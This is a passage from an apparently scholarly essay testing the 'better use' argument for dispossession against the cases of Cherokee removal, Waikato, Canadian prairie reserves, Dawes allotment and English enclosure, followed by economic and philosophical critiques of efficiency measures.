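President Thomas Jefferson supported the program partly because he thought hunting could no longer feed and clothe the Indians, but he also wanted their forests. In *To Benjamin Hawkins*, Jefferson (1803) told the official in charge that farming would let the Indians live on much less land just as white settlers were calling for more, which he called "a coincidence of interests". Nine days later, in *Jefferson to Harrison*, he told the governor of Indiana Territory that the government would speed up this transfer of land by selling goods cheaply at its trading houses. It would be glad to see influential Indians fall into debt, because people who couldn't pay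 their debts became willing to give up land. Jefferson expected farming to secure only a small part of the Indians' country and to free the rest for settlers.

The Cherokee adopted plough farming. Their legislature ordered a census in 1824, and in 1828 the Cherokee Phoenix, the nation's newspaper, printed the results. One district of about 2,600 people had 461 ploughs, 2,944 cattle and 397 spinning wheels. According to the Digital Public Library of America, the Cherokee published the census to show that they were "civilized".

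A federal census of 1835 is better evidence, because the man who ran it was in charge of moving the Cherokee west and had no obvious reason to flatter them. Gregg, in *Market Orientation and the Multifactor Productivity of Cherokee Indian Farmers Before Removal*, analysed its figures for 2,344 households. The 2,154 households without slaves cultivated an average of 12.65 acres each and grew about 230 bushels of corn, and 31 per cent of them sold grain. The 190 slaveholding households averaged 79 acres. Together they cultivated roughly 42,000 acres, more than a third of it on the slaveholders' farms. (The smaller farms grew about 18 bushels of corn for each cultivated acre, far less than the modern trials of Iroquois corn grown in mounds, though on different soil.)

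Supporters of removal said that only a few families of mixed ancestry had really become farmers. A House committee counted 230 such families in 1830, but 793 households in the 1835 census sold grain. Gregg also found that, among households without slaves, those that sold grain had the most productive farms, whatever their ancestry.

White farmers later worked the same land. Gregg (2003), in *A Measure of History*, compared Cherokee farms in 1835 with white farms in 1850 and found that an extra man or woman added about as much to the harvest on Cherokee farms as on white ones. But in western North Carolina, where some Cherokee remained, he found that white farms produced far larger surpluses than Cherokee farms in 1850. A defender of the better-user principle could cite that difference, though most of the Cherokee had lived elsewhere.

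In his first annual message, in 1829, President Andrew Jackson told Congress that Indians who stayed and obeyed state law would keep the land they had improved, but could not claim country they had merely seen from a mountain or crossed while hunting. By that standard, the Cherokee should have kept at least their 42,000 acres.

In February 1830 the House Committee on Indian Affairs endorsed Jackson's policy. Its spokesman, Bell, wrote in *Removal of Indians* that the first colonizers had treated God's command to subdue the earth either as a real duty or as one of several "plausible pretexts to cover mercenary enterprises". He thought the difference did not matter, because he based the American title on discovery and conquest. He mentioned the "superior right of agriculturists" mainly to explain why governments had sometimes left Indians enough land to farm.

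Bell also said openly that the government paid Indians what their forests were worth for hunting, sold the land at what it was worth for farming, and kept the difference. This arrangement worked only while Indians were willing to sell. Jefferson had expected Indian farmers to part with their forests, but the Cherokee adopted a constitution in 1827 and refused to give up more land. Bell complained that they now claimed to be as sovereign within their borders as the states were in theirs.

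Georgia extended its laws over the Cherokee, prospectors found gold on their land, and in 1832 the state began giving the land to white citizens by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, but nobody made the state comply. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a removal treaty without the approval of the nation's government. The treaty promised payment for houses and fields, but most owners did not want to sell. In 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee west. According to DocsTeach's *Register of Cherokee Indians Who Have Emigrated to the West of the Mississippi River*, more than 70,000 people from five southeastern nations were removed, and more than 10,000 of them died on the way.

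Demand for cotton land and gold explains the Cherokee's loss of their land better than concern about farming does. The Cherokee held about seven million acres in the East and cultivated less than one per cent of them, so someone who sincerely believed in the need principle might have argued for taking much of the forest, but could not have justified taking the farms. Some Cherokee could stay in North Carolina, largely because few planters wanted the steep land there and a white trader bought some of it on their behalf. Historians describe that part of the nation as the slowest to adopt white methods, so better farming does not explain their exemption.

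### Waikato

In the 1840s the Māori of Waikato, the river country south of Auckland, grew wheat for the settlers. Wheat was bulky and the roads were poor, so several tribes paid for water mills and sent flour to Auckland instead. *Importance of grain milling in colonial New Zealand*, an article in the national encyclopedia Te Ara, counts 37 Māori mills from 1846 to 1860. Māori growers also supplied Australia, according to Te Ara.

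The New Zealand text archive NZETC reproduces an account of the district from the early 1850s. The village of Rangiaowhia had about 450 acres of wheat, along with barley and oats, and many people were planting orchards. One new mill on the Waipa River cost £300, and several other villages were collecting money to build their own. Very few Europeans lived there, and Waikato District Council's *Historic Overview* lists among them a handful of millwrights the tribes employed.

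*Maori Flour Mill Returns*, Fenton's official return of 1856, described several of the mills as badly arranged, including one that the millwright had left not quite finished. Wheat prices also collapsed that year, and the trade was well below its peak by the early 1860s. But nobody could reasonably have called Māori hunters who had no use for their soil.

British troops invaded Waikato in July 1863 and attacked Rangiaowhia the following February. The colonial government confiscated about 1.2 million acres and later returned roughly a quarter of them.

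War is a serious alternative explanation for the confiscations. Men from Waikato had fought the British in Taranaki in 1860 and 1861, after the government bought land there over a chief's objection, and Governor George Grey said that Waikato was planning to attack Auckland. The government justified the confiscations as punishment for rebellion and did not claim that Māori farmed badly. But the tribes had chosen a Māori king in 1858 partly to stop land sales, and settlers were eager for the land. The law also let the government take land from people who had not fought, who then had to seek compensation. Fear of an attack may explain the invasion, but not why the government took so much farmland from people who had stayed out of the war.

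The Waikato case shows that productive farming gave a people little protection once a government had another reason to take its land. It is weaker evidence that colonizers used the better-use argument as a pretext, because the government hardly made that argument.

### The Canadian prairie reserves

On the Canadian prairies, officials made Indian farming less productive. *Two Acres and a Cow* (Carter 1989) describes reserve farmers in the Qu'Appelle district, in what is now southern Saskatchewan, who did fairly well in the 1880s despite drought and frost. They won prizes for wheat and cattle at the fairs against all competitors. Groups pooled their earnings to buy mowers and self-binders, which cut grain and tie it into sheaves.

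In 1888 the white residents of Battleford, further north, complained to their member of parliament that Indians were "taking away the market" by raising so much grain. The Indian commissioner, Hayter Reed, visited the town that year and agreed to leave the district's grain sales entirely to white settlers. In 1889 he announced that Indians across the region should farm like European peasants. Each family was to have an acre of wheat, part of an acre of vegetables and a cow or two, and to work with scythes and flails. Agents had to cancel purchases of machinery even when the farmers were spending their own money. Indians also needed a permit to sell their produce.

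Reed's own staff objected to harvesting by hand. Prairie summers are short, and ripe grain left in the field is easily lost to frost, hail or hot winds. One inspector watched a man in frail health cut about fifteen acres of fine wheat by hand while his wife bound it, and estimated they would lose nearly half of it. Another farmer, Black Mane, gave up his oxen and left his reserve when his agent told him to harvest by hand. Reed replied that it was better to grow less grain, or lose some of it, than to use machines.

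In 1896, a year of severe hailstorms, several agents broke the rule against machinery. The farmers at Crooked Lakes harvested more than 9,000 bushels of wheat and 3,500 of oats, which their agent said would have been impossible without machinery. The policy ended when Reed lost his post in 1897, but by then the cultivated area had grown only modestly on some reserves and had shrunk on others.

Meanwhile, surveyors were dividing the better reserves into forty-acre plots. On Pasquah's reserve, which had 174 people, the plots covered 6,560 of its 38,496 acres. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald favoured the surveys because they would show how much "surplus" land the government could sell. After 1896 new officials pressed bands to surrender land, and settlers who wanted it could point to idle fields and obsolete tools, conditions the government had helped to create.

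Historians once blamed the failure of reserve farming on a supposed Indian aversion to it. Sprague, in *Lost Harvests*, a review of Carter's later book of that name, reports that scholars have almost universally rejected this explanation, and that the standard one had become government parsimony. Parsimony does explain the shortages of oxen and seed. But a government that wanted to spend less on rations should have been glad to see farmers buy their own binders and sell more wheat. (Reed said he was worried about debt, but he also objected to bands buying machines together, which made them cheaper for each farmer.)

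Many white settlers also failed because of bad weather and poor soil. The Canadian Book Review Annual's *Lost Harvests* points out that white settlers, unlike Indian farmers, could leave and try elsewhere.

Racial ideology also played a part. Reed claimed that Indians could not go from barbarism to nineteenth-century machinery without passing through the stages in between. Yet his department had praised their machinery purchases as signs of progress until the peasant policy began, a year after his visit to Battleford. The timing suggests that the settlers' complaints mattered more than the theory. Carter (1990) concludes in *Lost Harvests* that government policy made it virtually impossible for reserve farming to succeed.

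Of these cases, this one is the strongest evidence that the colonizers were insincere, because nobody who wanted the land to produce more food would have taken binders away from the people farming it.

### Allotment in the United States

The Dawes Act of 1887 allowed the president to divide a reservation into private plots, usually 160 acres for a family and less for a single person. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years and could sell the "surplus" land. Many supporters said private ownership would turn Indians into self-supporting farmers.

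Indian landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. In *The Political Economy Of American Indian Allotment Revisited*, Gregg and Cooper (2010) note that the exact loss is uncertain because another 1934 count found nearly 52 million acres remaining. They attribute most of the loss to sales of surplus land. The government needed a tribe's consent to allot its reservation until 1903, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could act without it. Officials allotted about 6 million acres before 1904 and over 15 million between 1904 and 1920.

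The economist Leonard Carlson studied 33 reservations and concluded in 1981 that Indian farming had been growing before allotment and declined after it. Imre Sutton explains part of the reason in a 1981 review that shares the title of Carlson's book, *Indians, Bureaucrats, and Land*. Few Indians had money to invest in their plots, and many found they could earn more by leasing the land to whites. Some then worked for other people and gradually lost their farming skills.

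Carlson also asked whether officials chose reservations for allotment as guardians, favoring those whose residents would benefit most, or in response to outside demand, favoring those where settlers, speculators and merchants stood to gain most. Carlson found that outside demand fitted the record better.

The historian E. A. Schwartz disputes part of this picture in *What Were the Results of Allotment?* (2023), an essay for the Native American Documents Project. Indian Office reports show Indians cultivating 237,265 acres in 1887, 365,469 in 1904 and 890,700 in 1920. These figures are unreliable, since some agents copied the previous year's, but they don't suggest a general collapse in Indian farming.

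Schwartz argues that allotment's effect on farming depended on the land. On 13 reservations and similar units where the plots covered less than the tillable land, the area farmed almost doubled between 1887 and 1904, and grain production more than tripled. On 28 others, the government allotted about three times the tillable land, and grain production fell by almost half. At Siletz in Oregon, modern zoning classifies only about 340 of 2,320 sampled allotted acres as suitable for agriculture. If Schwartz is right, many Indians gave up farming because the government had given them land that wasn't worth farming.

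This makes the decline of Indian farming less certain than the loss of land. Allotment also seems to have caused deaths. In *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy on American Indian Mortality*, Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024) used census records to compare women who were different ages when their families received plots, and tribes whose land the government allotted at different times. They estimate that allotment raised child mortality by a little less than 20 per cent, and mortality up to age 25 by about a third.

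Historians disagree about how sincere the reformers were. Francis Paul Prucha thought eastern humanitarians had pushed the act through because they feared that Indians would otherwise lose everything. Schwartz read the minutes of the reformers' 1886 conference and found almost nothing about farming. When asked whether Indians would get seed and tools, Senator Henry Dawes said he didn't know whether Congress would be that generous. Carlson thought the reformers could have meant well even though settlers' interests shaped how officials carried out the program. Carlson's view seems plausible, and it would mean that sincere belief in the benefits of farming did little to protect Indian land.

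### Pretext and invalidity

Settlers' demand for land helps explain all four cases. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, found the same pattern more widely. Before 1871, Indigenous nations in the United States lost land faster when the neighbouring counties were more heavily settled. This doesn't by itself prove bad faith, because settlers who sincerely believed they would use land better would also have been most likely to claim neighbouring land. The prairie machinery ban and the seizure of Cherokee farms are better evidence of bad faith, because anyone who sincerely believed in putting land to good use would have had reason to oppose both.

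These four cases also can't show how often farming helped a people keep its land, because they include only peoples who farmed and lost land anyway. The Pueblo peoples of New Mexico had farmed for centuries and kept much of their land, though they also held Spanish grants that Congress confirmed. A proper test would compare farming and hunting peoples whose land settlers wanted equally. Bell's motives in 1830 are poor evidence of what John Cotton believed two centuries earlier.

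Even if every colonizer had been insincere, the better-use principle could still be sound. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant to leave because she hasn't paid her rent. She produces a receipt for every month, and he still tells her to leave because he wants the flat for his nephew. His first reason was a pretext, but landlords may still have the right to evict tenants who don't pay. Likewise, the removal of the Cherokee shows that the United States didn't follow the principle that farmers may keep the land they work, but it doesn't settle whether a better farmer has a right to take land from a worse one.

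But the landlord's conduct is a good reason not to let him decide who has paid. Colonial governments that changed their reasons when a people met the standard were similarly unfit to apply it, which strengthens the objection that letting governments judge their own claims invites abuse. Honest officials would not have been enough to prevent that abuse, since some of Reed's agents defended the farmers on their reserves and he overruled them.

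## English enclosure as a test where output did rise

The ban on machinery on the prairie reserves reduced harvests, so it can't show what would follow if a better-use claim were true. English enclosure is a better test. It converted open fields and commons into separately held plots and ended shared rights of use. Landowners defended it much as Locke had, by saying that enclosed land yielded more, and economic historians can check this against records of harvests and rents. The people who lost by enclosure and the people who gained belonged to the same nation and lived under the same law. If enclosure wronged the losers even where yields rose, false figures or foreign rule can't explain why it was wrong.

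### Open fields, common rights and waste

*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes Barton-upon-Humber, a Lincolnshire parish that enclosed its land around 1800. Before then, each farmer owned strips scattered across three large open fields, where villagers could graze animals after the harvest. The parish also had shared meadows by the river, pastures for cows and horses, and a marsh that people called waste.

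In parishes like Barton, people cut gorse, bracken and turf on uncultivated common land, mostly for fuel, and dug stone, clay and sand there for building. Rosenman's *On Enclosure Acts and the Commons* also lists foraging and sometimes hunting and fishing. A cottage family could therefore get fuel, some food and grazing for a cow from land that grew no wheat.

Not everyone had these rights. The lord of the manor usually owned the common, as the Cambridge population historians at Campop (2025) explain, and only people with common rights could pasture animals on it. Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, used charity land as a sample and estimated that 27 per cent of England was common in 1600. Most of it was closed to people without formal rights. Waste that the landless poor could use made up only 4 per cent of the country, and much of that was poor land.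 (It was still more than a million acres.)

Originally, a whole parish could be enclosed only if every landowner agreed. From the eighteenth century, landowners could instead ask Parliament for an act that overruled the objectors. They had to list each landowner in the parish, the value of each holding, and whether its owner consented, dissented or was neutral. Parliament set no official threshold until 1836, but it generally expected the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value to agree.

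The parishes for which Heldring and colleagues have detailed land records had 41 landowners on average. Because votes were weighted by the value of each owner's land, one owner with three-quarters of the total value could meet the usual threshold even if the other 40 all objected. A labourer who cut turf on the waste but owned no land had no vote.

### How much more the land produced

In the surveys from around 1836 that Heldring and colleagues use, parishes that enclosed by act of Parliament typically grew about 22 bushels of wheat an acre, and parishes that didn't grew about 21. This difference probably understates what enclosure did for a parish that still farmed in open fields, because many of the parishes without an act had already enclosed much of their land by private agreement and had less to gain from one.

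To deal with this, the researchers looked for something unrelated to a parish's soil or farmers that made it more likely to enclose. A committee made up mostly of local members of Parliament checked each enclosure bill, and some committees were stricter than others. For each parish, the researchers calculated the share of enclosure petitions from the 350 nearest parishes that had passed. Parishes whose neighbours' petitions usually passed were more likely to enclose. If that pass rate affected a parish's wheat only by making enclosure more likely, the researchers could use it to estimate the effect of enclosure.

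By one estimate, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent, though the margin of error runs from roughly 8 to 82 per cent. It also made landholding much more unequal, raising the Gini index by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74. The index is 0 when everyone's land is worth the same and 1 when one person owns all of it.

The assumption about the pass rate is plausible but cannot be proved. It has some support, because the pass rate was unrelated to a parish's wealth in 1525 or its suitability for wheat. The 45 per cent figure applies only to parishes whose enclosure depended on how strict their committee was. For the average parish, the researchers estimate roughly 10 per cent.

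By contrast, Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, found no reliable difference in efficiency between open and enclosed farms after allowing for climate and common rights. He measured efficiency as output relative to all the land, labour and other inputs a farm used. His data covered 231 farms and came from the agricultural writer Arthur Young's tours of England in the late 1760s. Open farms grew 24.5 bushels of wheat an acre and enclosed farms 22.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Open farms had significantly higher yields of barley and oats.

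Rents nevertheless rose when a parish enclosed. Allen argued that this was because enclosure acts cancelled existing leases, which let landlords charge more. On open farms, rent had taken only about a third of what was left after the farmer had paid for everything except land. On this account, most of the extra rent came out of farmers' incomes, and landlords could have got richer without any increase in output.

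Allen's data also count against the belief that villagers overgrazed commons until they were worthless. Farmers seem to have been willing to pay about six shillings more in rent for an acre that came with the right to graze one sheep on the common.

In *Commons Sense*, Gregory Clark asks why the owners of common land would have given up 15 per cent of their potential income for generations if enclosure was as profitable as its supporters claimed. He argues that enclosure raised efficiency only slightly, so the owners lost little by waiting.

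These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. If a farmer grows more wheat by spending more on manure and weeding, output per acre rises faster than efficiency. Heldring and colleagues found that rents rose by about 25 per cent on a separate sample of charity land. If rent was about 30 per cent of farming costs, and if the rise reflected better farming and not just harder bargaining, efficiency rose by only about 7.5 per cent. That is much closer to Clark's view than the wheat figure is.

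The places and dates differ too. Allen's farms were mostly on lighter soils that suited turnips, and he left out districts of permanent pasture, where enclosure may have helped more. Young saw the farms before most of the parliamentary enclosures, while the later yields come from the 1830s. Heldring and colleagues also object that nobody knows how Young chose his farms, some of which he heard about from landlords at the York races. But Young strongly favoured enclosure in those years, so he had no obvious reason to pick bad enclosed farms.

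Enclosure probably raised yields modestly on average and by a lot in some parishes. Those parishes are enough to test the better-use argument.

### What commoners lost

In *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (1990), the economic historian Jane Humphries argues that historians had underestimated the commons because much of what the commons supplied never appeared as wages. Women and children did most of the grazing and gathering. When a family lost its common rights, it depended more on wages and on whoever could earn them.

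A cow was often the most valuable thing a labouring family could keep on a common. Humphries uses contemporary estimates that put the profit from a cow at £3.25 to £6.25 a year. Tan (2002), in *'The Bull is Half the Herd'*, thinks such figures are too high, because about a third of cows failed to calve each year and so gave no milk. Her average is £2.48, which was still nearly seven weeks' wages for a male labourer and about half of what women in several southern counties earned in a year.

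At Baldon in Oxfordshire, Young found cottagers who still had two to four acres, as they had before enclosure, but no longer kept cows. Tan attributes this to the difficulty of getting a bull. In an open-field village, custom usually obliged a large landowner to provide one, and it ran with the common herd for months. After enclosure, a cottager had to hire a bull and hope that his cow conceived that day. Tan estimates that this cut the expected profit from a cow by about half.

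Enclosure commissioners gave land to people who could prove a common right. Tan calculates that a family that gave up its cow needed about 6.4 acres for the rise in rents to make up for the loss. Most owners of small common rights received two or three acres, and often less than one. People who had used the waste by custom but couldn't prove a right generally got nothing.

Some improvers thought the loss would do labourers good. Humphries quotes the Shropshire writer Joseph Plymley, who complained that the commons gave labourers "a sort of independence" and led them to miss days of work. He also thought a daughter who stayed at home to milk the family's cow would be better employed as a servant. Plymley described the same effect as Humphries but considered it a benefit.

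Commoners often resisted enclosure. In Northamptonshire, the historian J. M. Neeson found that they petitioned Parliament, refused to sign bills, obstructed surveyors and sometimes destroyed fences. At West Haddon in 1765, somebody advertised a football match on land about to be enclosed, and the crowd pulled up the fencing and burned it. Women took part in protests elsewhere, and the Economic History Society's *Reconsidering women's role in enclosure protest* notes that cottagers on the edges of commons could lose their livelihoods.

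### What critics could say where yields rose

In 1797 commoners from Raunds, also in Northamptonshire, told the House of Commons that landowners wanted to enclose the parish "under the pretence of improving lands". They said cottagers would lose the right to graze the animals that fed their families in winter, when local farmers would not sell them milk at any price. They also disputed the economic case, saying that they supplied graziers with cheap young livestock and that enclosure would make food more expensive and empty the town. Parliament passed the act despite their petition.

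If the petitioners were wrong about the economics and yields on a thousand acres of wheat rose by the full 45 per cent, from 20 bushels an acre to 29, the parish would grow 9,000 more bushels a year. The farmers would own the extra wheat, and the landowners would share in the gain through higher rents. A cottager who had given up her cow would have no claim on any of it.

She might still gain indirectly, through cheaper bread or more paid work. If those gains were worth more than £2.48 a year, she would be financially better off, so the facts about output matter to this complaint. But a larger harvest doesn't guarantee such gains. Allen concluded in *Enclosure and the Yeoman* that enclosure and large farms enriched landowners without benefiting consumers, workers or farmers.

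The size of the harvest has no bearing on who had agreed to the enclosure. Locke had required unanimous consent to enclose English commons, but parliamentary enclosure replaced this with a vote weighted by property. There is a good argument for requiring less than unanimity, since otherwise one stubborn owner could block a change that helped everyone else. But it doesn't justify counting a duke's consent hundreds of times more than a cottager's, or ignoring people who used the waste but owned no land.

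Small landowners also had more trouble paying for enclosure. Surveys, lawyers, roads and fences cost at least £12 an acre on average, according to Heldring and colleagues, and landowners shared the cost in proportion to their holdings. A farmer with 20 acres might have to pay £240 at once, nearly five times what his farm earned in a year. A large owner could borrow the money, but a small one might have to sell. In Barton, three families owned 63 per cent of the parish after enclosure.

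Landowners could have paid the losers more if the gains were large enough. Tan puts the average rise in rent at about £0.39 an acre in the first decade of the nineteenth century, or £390 a year on a thousand acres. If fifty families each lost a cow worth £2.48, compensating them would have cost £124. The rise in rent would have covered that sum but not the cost of enclosing, which at £12 an acre and 5 per cent interest comes to £600 a year.

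These averages come from different places and years, so the calculation is very rough, and many owners clearly expected to do better. But it suggests that some enclosures were worthwhile for their promoters only because others bore part of the cost. If an enclosure would have lost money once the cottagers were fully compensated, it is doubtful that it was an improvement even by the landowners' measure.

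The critics' case doesn't depend on fraud either. Most historians now think there was little corruption. Committees heard objections, commissioners held public meetings, and about a fifth of enclosure bills failed. The historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", but he added that it followed fair rules, which property owners had written. His complaint would apply even in a parish where the survey was accurate and the wheat grew as well as promised.

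### Draining the Fens

The Fens were a huge area of marsh and wet grassland in eastern England. Local people caught fish, eels and wildfowl there, cut reeds and peat, and grazed cattle when the water went down in summer. In the 1630s the Earl of Bedford and other investors began to drain the southern part, with the Dutch engineer Cornelius Vermuyden directing much of the work. The investors were to receive 95,000 acres in return. Commoners rioted and broke down embankments. A pamphlet of the 1640s accused the drainers of persuading members of Parliament that the Fens were a worthless quagmire, when the people who lived there knew otherwise.

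Drainage did raise farm output in the end, and the Fens now contain about half of England's best farmland. But it also made the land sink, which the drainers had not expected. Much of the soil was peat, which shrinks as it dries and then slowly rots in the air. Within a few decades the fields were lower than the rivers that were supposed to drain them, and they began to flood again. Farmers built windmills to lift the water, then replaced them with steam engines, and later with diesel and electric pumps. At Holme Fen, near Peterborough, a landowner sank an iron post into the peat around 1850 so that its top was level with the ground. The top is now about four metres above the ground.

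A claim to use land better is partly a forecast, and good early harvests are weak evidence of how the land will do over the next two centuries. An investor in 1650 could have been honest about the yields he expected and still have committed his successors to pumping water for as long as anyone wanted to farm there. The people who lost their fishing might have accepted that loss in exchange for permanent farmland, but nobody could have told them how long the farmland would last, and the remaining peat is still disappearing.

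### The reply that later generations gained

A defender of enclosure can point out that England had to feed a population that more than doubled between 1750 and 1830. Even if cottagers lost their cows, their great-grandchildren lived in a far richer country. Heldring and colleagues found that parishes that enclosed by act had more people working in manufacturing by 1831 and were more likely to have a textile mill. If this growth depended on enclosure, stopping it to save each cottager about a shilling a week would have been a terrible mistake.

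A defender of enclosure has to show that the growth in output depended on it. Allen found that open-field farmers were already growing turnips and clover, though somewhat less than farmers on enclosed land, and he credits small farmers with much of the rise in productivity before the nineteenth century. Part of England's later wealth would therefore have come without enclosure.

The defence of enclosure also holds only if England couldn't have had the same growth on fairer terms. Humphries cites work by the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann which suggests that a less brutal pace of enclosure would not have slowed growth significantly. Landowners could have left each cottager enough pasture for a cow, as the Earl of Winchilsea and other reformers proposed in the 1790s. If that would have delayed the gains by ten years, a defender of enclosure has to justify the losses by the ten years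 saved, not by the whole of modern prosperity.

Even then, the people who gained were mostly not the people who lost. A labourer who went without milk in 1800 received nothing from his descendants' factory wages. Some moral views allow a large enough benefit to later people to outweigh such a loss, especially if they would otherwise have gone hungry. On these views the defender could be right, but he would need a moral claim about whose gains can justify whose losses, and measurements of wheat output could not establish that claim.

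### How enclosure differed from conquest

English commoners had protections that Indigenous peoples usually lacked. They could petition a Parliament whose authority they mostly accepted, and go to court. If they became destitute, their parish had a legal duty to support them. Many received some land, and nobody expelled them from the country or replaced their government with a foreign one. Like most other people in England, most of them couldn't vote.

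A defender of enclosure could therefore condemn the removal of the Cherokee without contradicting himself, by arguing that a legislature may rearrange property among its own subjects for the common good but has no such power over another people. This position still requires fair treatment of the losers, so it doesn't excuse every enclosure act. It doesn't help a colonizer, because he would first have to show that he had authority over the people whose land he wanted.

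Some colonizers borrowed directly from England. *Enclosing the English Commons* (Harris 2022), a teaching case, describes Britain reproducing its rural land policies across Asia, Africa and the Americas. But these colonizers left out the rule that land went to people who already had legal claims to it. Under an English enclosure act, commissioners divided a parish's land among those people in rough proportion to their claims, however well or badly they farmed. An outsider who could have doubled the harvest received nothing unless he bought or rented land from somebody who had it.

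## Whether "better use" means anything apart from a chosen standard

A farmer who doubled a parish's wheat harvest would have said he was using the land better. The commoners of Raunds, who cared about winter milk, could have disagreed without disputing his figures. Locke used a third standard when he valued an Indian's harvest at its price in England.

Ranking two uses of land requires choosing a measure, a period of time and whose interests count. If different choices produce different rankings, a colonist who says only that he would use the land better has made an incomplete claim.

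### One valley and five measures

In a made-up example, one people could live in a valley of 1,000 acres by hunting, fishing and keeping small gardens, which would yield 100 rations a year for 100,000 hours of work. (A ration is enough food for one person for a year.) Farmers could instead plough the valley for wheat and get 400 rations a year for 500,000 hours of work.

| Measure | Hunting, fishing and gardens | Wheat |
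|---|---|---|
| Food per acre in an ordinary year | 0.1 rations | 0.4 rations |
| Food per 1,000 hours of work | 1 ration | 0.8 rations |
| Whole valley's harvest in the worst year of fifty | 80 rations | 40 rations |
| Soil after fifty years | As productive as before | Half as productive |
| Yearly output at market prices | $10,000 | $80,000 |

Wheat is better on food per acre and market price, and hunting is better on the other three measures. That doesn't make hunting better overall, because counting bushels per acre and calories per acre as separate measures would produce a tie.

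The ranking also depends on the period over which we compare the uses. Suppose the wheat harvest shrinks by four rations a year as the soil wears out. In the first year, wheat feeds four times as many people as hunting. In year 75 the two uses feed the same number, and after a century the wheat fields yield nothing. But by then the wheat will have produced about 20,000 rations in total, and hunting would need 200 years to produce as much.

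Which use is better also depends on who counts. If the wheat would belong to newcomers, hunting is clearly better for the hundred people who live off the valley now. Counting hungry people in a distant city favours wheat, while counting people who will be born in a hundred years favours hunting. The worst-year harvest also matters more to people who can't buy grain elsewhere.

People with a stake in the result tend to choose the measure that suits them, but a neutral surveyor in the invented valley would also have to choose one. Even the careful modern comparisons of Iroquois maize with European wheat rely on a chosen measure, grain per acre.

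### What people would pay and what they would accept

Economists often try to avoid choosing among physical measures by asking how much money each use is worth to the people concerned. A family that fears bad winters can put a high price on a reliable harvest, so nobody else has to decide how much reliability matters.

There are two ways to ask the question, and they can give very different answers. Willingness to pay is the most someone would give for a thing they don't have, and willingness to accept is the least they would take for a thing they have. In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives the example of Wimbledon tickets. If he won the right to buy them for £5 in the annual lottery, he wouldn't sell them for £50, but if he lost, he wouldn't pay £20 for them.

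Let m be a community's money and U be how well off it is. A community without the valley would pay at most p for it, where U(valley, m − p) = U(no valley, m). A community with the valley would accept no less than a to give it up, where U(no valley, m + a) = U(valley, m). Unless the community can borrow, p can't be larger than m. But a has no such limit, and sometimes no sum is enough, as the Lakota's refusal of payment for the Black Hills suggests.

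Suppose a community has $50,000 and would not give up its valley for less than $2 million. A wheat company would buy or sell the same valley for $300,000. If the community starts with the valley, it keeps it, because the company won't pay $2 million. If the company starts with the valley, the company keeps it, because the community can't pay $300,000. An economist could call either result efficient, because no sale would leave both sides better off. The two cases differ only in who had the land to begin with, which is what colonists and Indigenous peoples were usually arguing about.

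A loan wouldn't help the community much. To repay it, the community would have to make the valley earn about as much as the company would, which means ploughing it. Dworkin makes a similar point about labour. Agatha could write very profitable detective stories but would rather design interiors or spend time in her garden. If the law gave Sir George the right to her labour, she could buy it back only by borrowing against her future income, and then she would have to write as many detective stories for the bank as she had for him. So we can't decide who should own Agatha's labour by asking who would pay more for it, because the answer depends on who owns it already.

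### Gains that could compensate losses

Most changes in land use leave somebody worse off, so economists also need a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, describe the test that the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

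In the valley example, taking the land from the community fails the test because the company gains $300,000 and the community loses $2 million. But if the valley were worth $3 million to the company, the taking would pass even if the company paid nothing. Lozada (2021) points out that a theft passes whenever the thief is rich enough to have met the victim's price. The same theft fails if the thief is too poor to pay that price, however much he needs what he stole.

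Glick and Lozada conclude that every economic definition of an efficiency improvement is biased towards the wealthy. That seems right about the poor thief, but the test can also protect poor people who already have something. A colonist who had to beat the price at which a people would willingly leave its valley would face a much harder test than Locke's, which counted only what the people's harvest would sell for.

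In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a different problem with the Kaldor test. A change can pass the test, and then undoing the change can pass too, which is called a Scitovsky reversal. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, explain it with an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. A man and a woman each prefer one unit of wheat and one of cotton to two units of either. At first he has two units of wheat and she has one of cotton. Then some of the land changes from wheat to cotton, leaving him with one unit of wheat and her with two of cotton.

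This change passes the test because the woman could give the man a unit of cotton. He would then have one unit of each, which he prefers to his original two of wheat, and she would have one unit of cotton, as she did at the start.

But changing the land back also passes the test. The man would have two units of wheat again and could give one to the woman. She would then have one unit of each, which she prefers to two of cotton, and he would have one unit of wheat, as he did just before the land changed back. Someone who followed the test would keep converting the field back and forth forever.

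Just and colleagues think critics overstate this problem. A reversal can't happen if the winners actually pay the compensation. If people can produce the same range of goods before and after the change, a reversal also requires that somebody buy less of some good as they get richer. If new methods change that range, reversals are possible only when people can now produce more of one good but less of another.

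Ploughing up a hunting ground can fit the last description, because the valley then yields more bread but can no longer yield as much venison. Just and colleagues reply that a government can usually choose among many mixtures, such as ploughing half the valley, and that considering all of them removes the special problem that new methods create. This is reasonable if half the valley supports half the deer. But if the herd leaves when the first fence goes up, the government has only two options, and the problem remains.

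### Dworkin on whether wealth is a value

Suppose economists solved all these problems and could always identify the use that people would pay most for. Dworkin's main objection is that this use might not be better in any way.

Dworkin was arguing against Richard Posner, a legal scholar who thought judges should try to maximize social wealth. On Posner's view, a society maximizes its wealth when each thing belongs to whoever is willing and able to pay most for it. Dworkin imagines that Derek owns a book he would sell for $2, and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without making him pay, social wealth rises by $1.

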